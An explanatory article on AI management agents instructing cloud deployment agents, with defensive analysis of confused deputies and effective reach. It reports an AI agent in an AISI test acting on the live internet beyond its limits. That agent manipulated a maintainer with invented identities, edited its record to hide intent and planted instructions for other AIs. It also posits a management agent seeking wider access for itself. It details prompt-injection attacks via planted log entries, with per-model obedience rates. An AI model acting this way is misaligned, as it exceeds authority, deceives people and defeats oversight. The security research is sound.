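# Cloud management agents that instruct deployment agents: unauthorised resources and weakened security settings

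## How cloud changes are made and what agents now do

In cloud computing, a company rents servers, databases, storage and networks, called resources, over the internet from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The company arranges these resources by sending instructions to the provider. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of those instructions, by hand or in scripts. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which tools to use and in what order, now do part of this work. Some agents monitor a system and diagnose its faults, while other agents or automated pipelines carry out the changes.

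Dividing the work this way limits risk because a read-only agent does little direct damage. But it may still ask another agent to make a change. If an attacker steers the request, or the model behind it makes a mistake, the result may be unauthorised servers or weaker security settings. Whether such a request is carried out depends largely on cloud systems that predate the agents.

### From a request to a changed resource

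The control plane is the set of interfaces through which a cloud provider accepts requests to create and change resources. An engineer uses it to add a server to an online shop, for example. It is separate from the traffic that the resources carry, such as a customer loading the shop's web page.

A caller needs an identity to make a request. This is usually a role, which is a cloud identity with attached permissions that a person, program or agent can assume temporarily. Azure's counterpart for programs is a managed identity. The caller assumes the role, receives temporary credentials and sends a request that names an operation and a resource. The provider verifies the credentials and checks whether the role's permissions cover that operation on that resource. If they do, the provider makes the change. Otherwise it returns an error.

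This check uses the caller's identity, the operation, the resource and sometimes circumstances such as the caller's network address, but not the reason for the request. If a forged message persuades an authorised caller to order a server, the order is technically identical to a legitimate one. Permissions are also settings in the control plane, so a caller whose role allows it to change them can expand another program's permissions with a single request.

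Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, compare these interfaces to the system calls of an operating system, because every request a user makes of the cloud must become one or more calls to them. Engineers rarely write these calls directly. They click through a web portal, type commands, or write programs with the provider's software libraries. In each case, the request goes straight to the provider and takes effect without review unless their company has added a review step.

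With infrastructure as code, engineers instead write files that describe the resources they want, and a tool such as Terraform compares the description with what exists and works out the calls needed to close the difference. A small edit to a file can therefore cause a large change in the cloud. One task set by Yang and colleagues was to switch an Azure virtual machine from the standard type to the "spot" type, which the provider can reclaim at short notice. This took a change to one attribute in the Terraform file, but it meant destroying the machine and building another.

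Companies usually keep such files in a shared repository. An engineer proposes an edit as a pull request, colleagues or automatic checks review it, and once someone merges it, a pipeline (an automated series of steps) runs Terraform under the pipeline's own role. The engineer who wrote the edit may have no cloud permissions. The repository keeps a readable history of changes, and the review gives the company a chance to stop a bad one. However, anyone who can get an edit merged can in effect use the pipeline's permissions. A direct call skips the repository and so produces drift, a difference between the resources that exist and those the code describes.

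### Management agents and deployment agents

A management agent is an AI agent that monitors a cloud system, diagnoses problems, and proposes or requests changes. Some writers call it an infrastructure agent. A deployment agent is an AI agent, or a pipeline driven by one, that holds the credentials to create, change or remove cloud resources. One product can do both jobs.

Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes an example of the management job. When a firewall blocks traffic that it should let through, a monitoring alarm triggers a notification. A small program signs the details and forwards them to AWS DevOps Agent, Amazon's agent for investigating faults. Without anyone asking it to start, the agent reads the firewall's logs and rules, the network's routing tables and the record of recent configuration changes. It then names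 a likely cause and presents a plan for fixing it.

A deployment agent takes over once that plan is complete. An ordinary pipeline runs whatever the merged files describe, without judgement. A deployment agent receives a request, often in plain language, and works out which operations would satisfy it. It may refuse a request that a pipeline would have run, or accept one because the explanation was persuasive.

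Keeping the two jobs apart follows least privilege, the rule of giving an identity only the permissions its current task needs. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* reports that researchers who surveyed AI agents in network and IT operations go further. They want the language model to draft changes but never execute them, and every change to pass through a gate over which the model has no authority. A company with a management agent and a deployment agent does not meet this standard, though it may appear to, if the deployment agent decides by reading what the management agent wrote, because the gate is then a second language model that text can also sway.

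### Three routes from one agent to the other

The most direct route is a message, which agents from different makers can exchange through an open protocol called A2A (Agent2Agent). In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced that other agents could call DevOps Agent over A2A or over MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and that customers could attach their own sub-agents. The monitoring company New Relic has since linked its Autopilot agents to DevOps Agent, and they investigate incidents together, according to TMCnet's *New Relic Unveils Agent-to-Agent Integration with AWS DevOps Agent* (2026). The data they exchange includes logs, metrics, and records of configuration changes and access policies, according to DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution*. The link is in public preview, and both accounts describe joint diagnosis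 but do not mention one agent ordering changes from the other. Even so, joint diagnosis already lets text from one company's agent influence the conclusions of another's.

A ticket or pull request is slower. The management agent describes the problem and the proposed change in the system where the company tracks its work, and a person or a deployment agent picks it up later. Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent, its counterpart to the Amazon product, can open issues on GitHub, the code-hosting service, or work items in Azure DevOps. AWS advertises "agent-ready instructions" that DevOps Agent produces alongside its repair plans, which suggests that the company expects other agents to read them. A ticket leaves a lasting record that a person can inspect before anything happens. However, a deployment agent working through a queue may treat every item as a colleague's request unless the system marks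 which ones an agent wrote.

The management agent can also trigger a pipeline. Azure SRE Agent can start workflows in GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs from a repository, or in Logic Apps, Microsoft's workflow service. The workflow runs with the credentials its owners gave it, which may be much broader than the agent's. If the workflow contains no model, no part of it judges whether the request makes sense, so safety depends on what the workflow can do and which values the agent may pass in. Events can also trigger agents. According to *What's new*, AWS's change log for DevOps Agent, an event in a connected system has been able to start a customer's custom agent since 14 September 2026. Previously, only a schedule could. A company could chain such triggers so that an alarm leads to a change with no person in between.

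### What the products do as of late 2026

AWS DevOps Agent began as an almost pure management agent. AWS (2026) made it generally available on 31 March and presented it as an operations teammate that resolves and prevents incidents across AWS, other clouds and a company's own machines. According to its security documentation of June 2026, the agent's tools could not alter resources and could create only tickets and support cases. AWS counted this limit as a safeguard against prompt injection (text placed in data that an AI model reads and treats as an instruction), because a hostile instruction could not then modify the customer's infrastructure. The safeguard works when the agent acts alone, but not once a deployment agent acts on its tickets, because writing a ticket is then enough to start a change.

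The limit lasted until 25 August 2026, when AWS introduced "directed actions", changes that an operator explicitly asks the agent to make in a connected account. They are off by default, and each needs an operator's approval. Three days later an engineer who signs as Takayama (2026) published a trial, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. He broke a demonstration system on purpose, let the agent find the fault, and told it to carry out its own repair plan. The agent asked for approval and, once he gave it, restored the missing network route. In another scenario the product refused a repair involving a firewall rule because the operation was not among those AWS supports.

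In June, AWS (2026) also gave the product a preview feature that reviews and tests code changes before release. A company that relies on this feature uses the same product to diagnose faults in production and to advise on which changes may be released to production.

AWS announced the general availability of a successor, AWS Ops Agent, at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that the agent can review changes before they reach production and help investigate and resolve issues. It is unclear from that article whether the August approval rule also applies to Ops Agent. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that at the same conference AWS announced IAM for Agents, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

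Azure SRE Agent can do more of the deployment job itself. According to Microsoft's May 2026 documentation, it can run almost any operation in Azure's command-line tool, except deletions and a few others. It can create resources, and Microsoft also lists assigning roles as an example. A new agent starts with read-only permission. The customer decides what else its managed identity may do, and whether a person must approve each change or the agent may act on its own. With write permissions and the autonomous setting, a single agent can notice a fault, diagnose it and change production. A customer who wants to keep these jobs separate can leave the agent with read access and have it open work items.

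Google Cloud is in the same market, though the evidence here is thin. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*, Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, lists Google Cloud with GitHub, GitLab, Harness and Datadog among vendors with features like AWS's. She was talking about agents that find and repair security flaws, which are a related but different product.

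### A shop with two agents

A hypothetical online shop runs in a single cloud account. Its order service saves a receipt for each sale in one storage area. Other storage areas in the account hold customer records and backups.

The shop's management agent has a read-only role, so it can see logs, measurements and settings throughout the account but cannot change them. The deployment agent's role lets it change production, including the permissions of other roles, and it takes requests from the management agent as messages. The shop's engineers set the agents up this way so that routine repairs would not have to wait until morning.

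One night the receipts stop saving. The management agent reads the order service's log and finds repeated errors where the storage system denied access. Among them is an entry containing a recommendation to expand the service's access from one storage area to all the shop's storage. The management agent writes to the deployment agent, describes the failure, cites the log entry and asks it to grant the broader permissions.

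Much of this request is true. The order service has lost access, and the change would bring the receipts back. A far narrower change that restored access only to the receipts would also bring them back. The deployment agent's role permits both changes, and the control plane would accept either call.

What the message does not reveal is why the management agent sent it, and there are three quite different possibilities.

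An outsider may compromise the management agent and control the requests it sends, either by planting a log entry that the model reads and obeys or by taking over the software that runs the agent. Planting an entry can be easy because application logs often record text from users.

The management agent may instead be pursuing an aim of its own that the shop never approved. For example, its model may have come to favour wider access for the systems it manages, regardless of its instructions. In that case there may be no attacker, and the log entry is only a convenient justification. The agent could even have made up the entry, and a deployment agent that does not check the log itself would not know.

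The agent may also be mistaken. The entry might be stock advice that a programmer wrote into an error message, and the agent followed it because it would work. Errors like this were common in early trials. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, an agent that wrote Terraform files succeeded in only a third of its attempts to update existing machines, partly because the record of what already existed was too long to pass to the model. Those agents ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so the failure rate is well out of date. Better models reduce the risk of acting on a partial picture of the account, but do not necessarily remove it.

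The request could be worded identically in all three cases, and could do the same damage if the deployment agent complies, but the remedies differ. Screening the log for planted instructions may stop the outsider who wrote the entry, but it does nothing about a model with its own aim. If the deployment agent offers the narrower permission, a mistaken agent will probably accept it, since it solves the original problem. An agent under an attacker's control, or one seeking the access for itself, has reason to reword the request and send it again, or to try filing a ticket.

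## How a management agent comes to issue a harmful instruction

The log entry that misled the shop's management agent could have come from any visitor to the shop's website. When an application cannot process a request, it usually writes an error message to its log and includes the input that caused the failure, because engineers need that input to find the fault. A visitor who types a sentence into the product number field may therefore get it into the log without a password or access to the cloud account.

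Older monitoring programs count errors or match them against fixed patterns, so the wording of the visitor's sentence has no effect on them. A management agent reads the wording to find a cause and a remedy, and if the sentence offers both, the agent may stop investigating. A language model cannot reliably tell a programmer's advice from a stranger's when both appear in the same line of text.

The cloud provider's own records have the same weakness, because strangers write part of them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating intrusions with decoy resources, lists several values that the client chooses and the provider copies into its records, including the names of stored files, request parameters and the text a browser sends to identify itself. The provider is right to copy these values exactly, since an altered record would be useless as evidence.

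Some monitoring services accept error reports directly from the public. Sentry, which collects errors from websites, gives each site a credential that can submit reports but not read them. The site embeds this credential in its pages so that visitors' browsers can send error reports. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Tenet used such a credential to file a false error report, formatted to look like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asked an AI coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. The site's owner need not have made any mistake, because Sentry documents the credential as safe to publish, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

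### What eight models did with planted log entries

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, measured how often models act on instructions planted in cloud logs and similar records. The benchmark consists of 42 pieces of text stored in real AWS resources, including application logs, error reports, build output and records of account activity. Ten are harmless, and the other 32 contain a planted instruction to widen permissions, copy data out, change a setting, create a resource or run an attacker's program. Some of these are crudely labelled as a system override. Others imitate a company's repair procedures, with invented reference numbers, or split the instruction across several lines.

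Each model played a cloud debugging assistant with three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The test program intercepted every command, so nothing in the cloud changed. Shah ran each planted entry five times, which gives 160 trials per model under each of three prompts. In the main prompt, Shah told the model that it could investigate and fix problems; in the second, to report its findings without applying fixes; and in the third, to carry out any fix it identified. The table gives results for the main prompt, except in the column for models told not to apply fixes.

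| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command although told not to apply fixes | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
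| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. Six of the eight models ran an attacker's program in at least some trials, while the two Claude models never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran any planted command, although with 160 trials its true rate on these entries could be as high as 2.3%.

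The wording of an entry also affected whether a model obeyed it. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always rejected one crude entry and always obeyed another that cited a made-up procedure. Devstral 2 justified running a planted command by stating that the resolution was documented in the logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one entry as suspicious and removed the address to which data would have been sent, but still changed the production setting as the attacker wanted.

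The 19.4% figure for Sonnet 4.6 counts the 31 of 160 trials in which the model ran a dangerous command that it had devised itself, not the planted one. It recognised the attack in 115 of the 160 trials. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text did influence it. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on logs with planted text, so much of its risky behaviour may have had nothing to do with the attack. Shah identified dangerous commands with an unvalidated list of text patterns, which a legitimate repair to a permission could also match.

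Llama 3.3 ran a dangerous command on 44% of the harmless logs, which makes it a hazard to production even if nobody attacks it. Some of those logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, to test whether a model would repeat them.

Cloud providers sell filters that screen text for prompt injection before a model acts on it. Azure's Prompt Shield flagged only the crudest of the 32 planted entries, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one but also wrongly flagged a harmless log. AWS's filter did not inspect the data that tools return, so Shah could not score it. The filters detected the same instructions once Shah removed the surrounding log format, apparently because timestamps, service names and fault descriptions make a planted instruction look like ordinary operations text. Checking the commands that the models proposed worked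 somewhat better than checking what they read.

LogJack has several limitations. Shah wrote all the entries by hand and did not rework them against the models that resisted, which a determined attacker would do. The two command tools accepted any command, while a real agent's tools may be much more restricted, and Shah did not test any production agents. Shah ran the trials on 9 and 10 April 2026, before the release of several stronger models.

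Telling the model not to apply fixes cut most rates to near zero, and a read-only management agent already works under a rule like that. But a company with two agents could easily misread this result, because Shah counted commands and not recommendations. A model that ran nothing but reported that the service needed broader permissions would count as safe in this test, even though in the shop that report goes to the deployment agent.

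### Getting a false remedy into the diagnosis

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) counted recommendations. AIOps is the industry's name for AI in IT operations, the work that management agents do. The study's attacker can reach only the target's public interface and knows nothing about the agent behind it.

The attacker first checks what software the site runs, then sends many faulty requests with the same short text in various fields. Some of this text enters the telemetry (logs, measurements and records of how requests travel through a system). The burst of errors also sets off an alarm, which starts the agent. The agent looks for the cause of the errors and finds the attacker's text, which offers an explanation.

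That sentence gives a plausible cause and a matching repair. The agent keeps doing its job, and the false repair looks like a quick way to finish it. In classic prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker tells the agent to ignore its instructions or abandon its task.

The researchers ran the attack against three demonstration applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They tried to get the agent to choose one of three kinds of repair: adding a software source that the attacker controls, returning to an old version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting, such as replacing an encrypted connection with an unencrypted one. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and counted a trial as a success if the agent recommended or carried out the intended repair. Another model judged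 whether each trial succeeded, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

The attack's average success rate was 90%. The rate was lowest on the hotel site, at 82%, because outsiders could insert text only into records of web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled it. The attack succeeded in 84% of trials with GPT-4.1 and 96% with GPT-4o. It also worked during scheduled inspections, when no alarm had sounded. In that test, the combination of agent and model that had best resisted the attack still gave the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs.

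GPT-4o's 96% here isn't directly comparable with its 52.5% in LogJack, because LogJack required the exact planted command, while Pasquini and colleagues accepted any equivalent repair and tailored the planted text to each application. Their measure suits the shop's management agent better, since that agent only gives advice. However, they tested older models, and LogJack's results for the Claude models show that resistance to planted text has improved, at least in some models and against text that wasn't tailored to them.

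The researchers also tried ten stock prompt injections, three times each, in the setting most favourable to the attacker, and all of them failed. In just over half of the runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. A company that sees its agent refuse such phrases has therefore learned little about whether it would resist the quieter, tailored texts. Of the three detectors the researchers tried, Microsoft's and Meta's flagged none of the tailored texts, and a research system called DataSentinel flagged 15%.

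An agent that accepted the false cause often made it more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. If a deployment agent or an engineer then checks the message against the system, much of it will match, as with the request in the shop.

### Removing strangers' text from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence, AIOpsShield, that identifies text from outsiders instead of trying to recognise hostile text. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a unique marker through the application's public inputs and searches the telemetry for it to find the entries that outsiders can write to. For each of these entries, a language model drafts a template that separates the application's fixed wording from the part that came from outside.

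Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces any outside text in a log entry with a neutral label before the agent reads the entry. A user name containing repair advice becomes "User#12". The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still link a hundred errors to a single user. Engineers can still read the original log.

None of the attacks succeeded against agents protected by AIOpsShield. To test whether the missing text hurt performance, the researchers gave an agent 12 ordinary fault-handling tasks, three times each. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. The loss looks negligible, but the test is weak because the agent failed about half its runs either way.

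The method depends on the defender finding every place where outsiders can write, and a new release of the application may add more. It also depends on entries having a stable structure. LogJack included build output and incident reports, which can contain free prose from suppliers and colleagues, and stripping that prose could remove information the agent needs. Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who can poison other inputs or install a malicious tool would get past the defence.

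Logging the agent's reasoning in stages can help engineers investigate a harmful instruction afterwards. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that splits diagnosis into four recorded stages, so that engineers can find the one that went wrong, correct it, and rerun the work from there. Such a record could help the shop's engineers find where the demand for broader permissions first appeared, though it would not keep a planted entry out.

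Later demonstrations used commercial products. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, a second-hand account by the security company PointGuard AI, describes attacks that researchers showed at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. In one, Cloudflare, a service that protects websites, blocked a hostile request and logged it. An AI agent reviewing the log followed an instruction in the request and changed the site's DNS, the directory that tells browsers where to find the site, to point to an attacker's destination. In another, a poisoned Sentry error report influenced a fix written by one AI system, which another coding agent then trusted. The Cloudflare attack had a high success rate against Anthropic's Claude Code, but PointGuard AI warns against generalising from a laboratory result to other models and deployments.

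### A compromised tool or update

An attacker who can alter the agent's own software can make it issue harmful instructions without using the logs. In July 2025, an attacker altered the extension that adds Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build configuration contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

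According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the attacker made the commit on 13 July, and the extension had nearly a million installs. The code contained a prompt that, in Shah's summary, ordered an AI agent to delete storage, shut down servers and remove user identities from AWS accounts. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when a developer launched the extension and was supposed to pass the prompt to an agent by calling Amazon Q's command-line program. A syntax error in the code prevented the call. AWS found that the code had not changed any customer environment. AWS also revoked the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

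The attack failed because of the attacker's own mistake, so the case does not show that any safeguard would have stopped it. Amazon Q Developer is a programming assistant, not a management agent in the sense used here, but the same route would work equally well against a management agent. AIOpsShield would not have intercepted the instruction, because the instruction came with the program rather than through the application's telemetry. A bad update can also reach every customer who installs it, while a planted log entry reaches only the company whose application recorded it.

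Files that a tool loads with a project can have a similar effect. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software beneath the Amazon Q plugins that could let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically if a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it. In an earlier bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged that its coding tools could run some ordinary commands for searching and printing files without asking the user, which left an opening for prompt injection from a malicious file. A company that vets its agent at purchase would also have to vet later updates and project files.

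### Exposed data and stolen credentials

An attacker who steals the credentials that the management agent uses to send messages or file tickets can write the request directly, without having to persuade the agent, and the deployment agent will see the correct sender. Monitoring the management agent's reasoning would not reveal the theft, because the agent took no part in the request. In one of the DEF CON demonstrations that PointGuard AI describes, a crafted alert in the monitoring service Datadog led a coding agent to run commands that exposed credentials. A management agent's credentials might leak in a similar way.

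Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's management agent, had a flaw that let outsiders with no privileges obtain information over the network, without any user clicking or approving anything. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-32173, dates from 2 April and describes improper authentication in the agent's gateway. Microsoft scored the flaw 8.6 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, so it did not by itself let outsiders change cloud resources. Microsoft hosts the service and lists an official fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of 3 April.

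Microsoft did not specify in the record which data an outsider could read. If a leak of this kind included credentials, an attacker could then use them to make changes, but only those the credentials allow. Even harmless-looking details can help an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows which software a system runs can write a more convincing false diagnosis, and management agents handle a great deal of such information.

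### Harmful requests without an attacker

Mistakes are probably the most common source of bad requests. *SREGym* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that do site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agents tested correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of faults and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model. These results date from May 2026, so they are a better guide to current agents than the early trials by Yang and colleagues.

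In the benchmark, every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault it was looking for, even when the anomaly was unrelated noise. In several cases an agent found evidence of the true cause but disregarded it because it did not fit the noise it had taken for the fault. The agents tended to recover when they tested their own hypotheses. Their habit of accepting the first plausible anomaly may help explain why planted log entries work so well, since an entry that comes with its own explanation is easy to accept.

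Stratus running on Sonnet 4.6 had the best repair rate because it could undo a failed repair and try again. That design is sensible for a server that will not start, but less reassuring when a repair widens permissions. Someone may use the wider access before the agent withdraws it, and the agent may never withdraw it if the repair does not appear to fail. In the shop, the receipts would start saving again, so the repair would look like a success.

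A model may also knowingly take a harmful step because the step helps with its task. The clearest recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, spread across seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

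That leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs with at least one unsanctioned action, although most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also placed instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and execute them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

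The conditions were unusual, and AISI urges caution in interpreting the results. It deliberately opened internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents an offensive task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

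A management agent has a different job from an agent hired to break into a network, so the rate in these runs is weak evidence of how often a management agent would misbehave. How the misconduct arose is more relevant. Nobody instructed Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the deception to persistent pursuit of the assigned task. The model could not put code into the project itself, so it tried to manipulate someone who could. The shop's management agent also has a goal it cannot reach with its own permissions, and it can directly instruct an agent that has the permissions it lacks.

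## How one agent gains the use of another agent's permissions

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for a party that lacks that authority, because someone induced it to. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics for Tymshare in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers let it write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging information. The operating system allowed this because the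 compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep a list of them and update it whenever a new one was added. The compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

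Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and Tymshare. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging file and Tymshare's to write the statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which one it was using. When the customer supplied a file name, the compiler used its own permission to write to that file, and the operating system never checked whether that permission was meant for the customer's request.

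Tymshare then added a command that let the compiler state whose authority it was using, so an attempt to overwrite the bills on the customer's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the command did not extend easily to things other than files. Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no capability for the billing file could not ask the compiler to write to it.

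### The shop's request at the control plane

In the shop, the management agent corresponds to the customer and the deployment agent to the compiler. The management agent has read-only access, so its request for wider storage access does not come with permission to make that change.

If the deployment agent agrees, it calls the control plane with its own credentials. The call contains nothing about the management agent, so the provider checks only the deployment agent's credentials and role, and that role permits the change. If the management agent had sent the same call under its own role, the provider would have refused it.

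The provider's activity record has the same gap. It lists the deployment agent's role as the caller, so an engineer investigating the change must find the original message elsewhere.

Hardy's remedy suits the shop less well than it suited Tymshare. The Tymshare customer was not supposed to write to the billing file, so checking the customer's own authority would have given the right answer. The management agent, however, is supposed to request repairs that it cannot make itself. If the deployment agent could use only the management agent's permissions, it could not widen access to all the storage, but it also could not make the narrow repair that restores the receipts. The shop therefore needs a list of the changes that the management agent may request, separate from the list of those it may make itself. Few companies that connect two agents are likely to have written such a list, because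 permission systems do not require one.

Unlike the compiler, a deployment agent may refuse a request that makes no sense, but the shop cannot rely on a model's judgement as much as it can on withholding the permission.

### Adding up an agent's reach

An agent's effective reach is everything it can cause to happen in the cloud, whether or not it makes the call itself. For an agent *a*, the reach R(a) is:

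R(a) = P(a) ∪ P(b₁) ∪ P(b₂) ∪ … ∪ P(bₙ)

P(a) is the set of permissions that *a* holds itself. The agents b₁ to bₙ are all those that will act on *a*'s requests, directly or through other agents. The symbol ∪ means the sets are combined, with any permission that appears in several counted once.

Suppose the shop's engineers decide that one deployment agent has too much power, so they give the job of changing permissions and firewalls to a third agent, the access agent. The deployment agent can send requests to the access agent because new servers often need permissions. At first, the management agent sends its findings only to people. The engineers then let it send requests to the deployment agent too.

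| Agent | Own permissions | Reach before the new connection | Reach after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management agent | Read logs, read settings | Read logs, read settings | All six permissions |
| Deployment agent | Restart services, create servers | Restart services, create servers, change role permissions, change firewall rules | Unchanged |
| Access agent | Change role permissions, change firewall rules | Change role permissions, change firewall rules | Unchanged |

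Adding one connection gives the management agent the use of six permissions instead of two. Two of the four new ones belong to the access agent, which the management agent does not contact directly. An auditor who opened the management agent's role would still find only its two read permissions, because the engineers changed no permission settings. As with Tymshare's compiler, each part was acceptable until someone added something elsewhere in the system.

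The split also achieved less than the engineers probably hoped. It removed two permissions from the deployment agent's role, but that agent can still get the changes they allowed by asking the access agent to make them. The split would limit what the deployment agent can do only if the access agent refused some of its requests.

The formula also applies to people. The visitor who typed repair advice into the shop's website has no permissions in the cloud account, but if the management agent adopts that advice and the other agents comply, the visitor's reach also includes all six permissions.

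The formula can overstate the danger because it treats an agent that accepts some requests as if it accepted all of them. If the access agent's software can process only firewall requests from the deployment agent, the management agent's reach falls to five permissions. Software can enforce such a limit reliably, so a software limit is a stronger reason to remove a permission from the total than a model's tendency to refuse certain requests.

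It can also understate the danger, because one of the six permissions in the table is the power to change role permissions, which could extend the total to most of the account. A company working out its agents' reach should therefore treat the power to change permissions as equivalent to everything it could grant.

### Two disputed cases from Kubernetes

Two 2026 reports by the security researcher Justin O'Leary describe the same fault in programs that contain no language model. Both concern Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Each team that shares a cluster usually works in a separate part of it, called a namespace.

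Google's Config Connector lets developers manage cloud resources through Kubernetes. A developer submits a file that describes the desired resource, and Config Connector creates that resource using its own service account, Google's name for a program's identity. The developers need no Google Cloud credentials, so fewer credentials can leak.

O'Leary's *ConfigConfusion* (2026) reported that a developer with no Google Cloud permissions could use this arrangement to become an owner of the company's entire Google Cloud organisation. The developer submits a file to request the owner role, and Config Connector grants it. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2026), an analysis by the data security company Varonis, explains why neither Kubernetes nor Google Cloud blocks the request. Kubernetes checks whether the developer may submit that type of file in that namespace, not what the file will do in Google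 Cloud. Google Cloud then checks whether Config Connector's service account may grant the role, without identifying the developer who requested it.

O'Leary told Google about the problem on 8 March. On 27 March a Google engineer replied "Nice catch!" and filed a high-priority bug. *Google told researcher 'Nice catch!' Then denied bug bounty* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Google reversed its position on 7 April, telling O'Leary that the software was working as intended and that he would receive no reward, but that the product team might still change it. The bug was still open and unfixed in mid-June.

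Google blames the risk on how customers configure Config Connector. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Google Told Researcher 'Nice Catch!' Then Denied Bug Bounty*, Google said the attack works only if the customer has made Config Connector's service account an administrator of the whole organisation, which goes against Google's published advice. The attacker would also need a way into the customer's environment. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* describes a safer option, in which each namespace has its own service account with its own permissions.

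O'Leary and Google largely agree on what the software does but disagree on who is at fault. O'Leary goes too far when he writes that every organisation running Config Connector is exposed, since the takeover requires a service account with organisation-wide authority and a developer who is allowed to submit files that grant permissions. But an attacker may already have the necessary access without breaking in. O'Leary's examples include an intern, a contractor and a compromised pipeline. Varonis accepts Google's account as technically accurate but faults the documentation, because an administrator can easily give the service account that authority and let developers submit those files without noticing that the two decisions together give developers control of the organisation.

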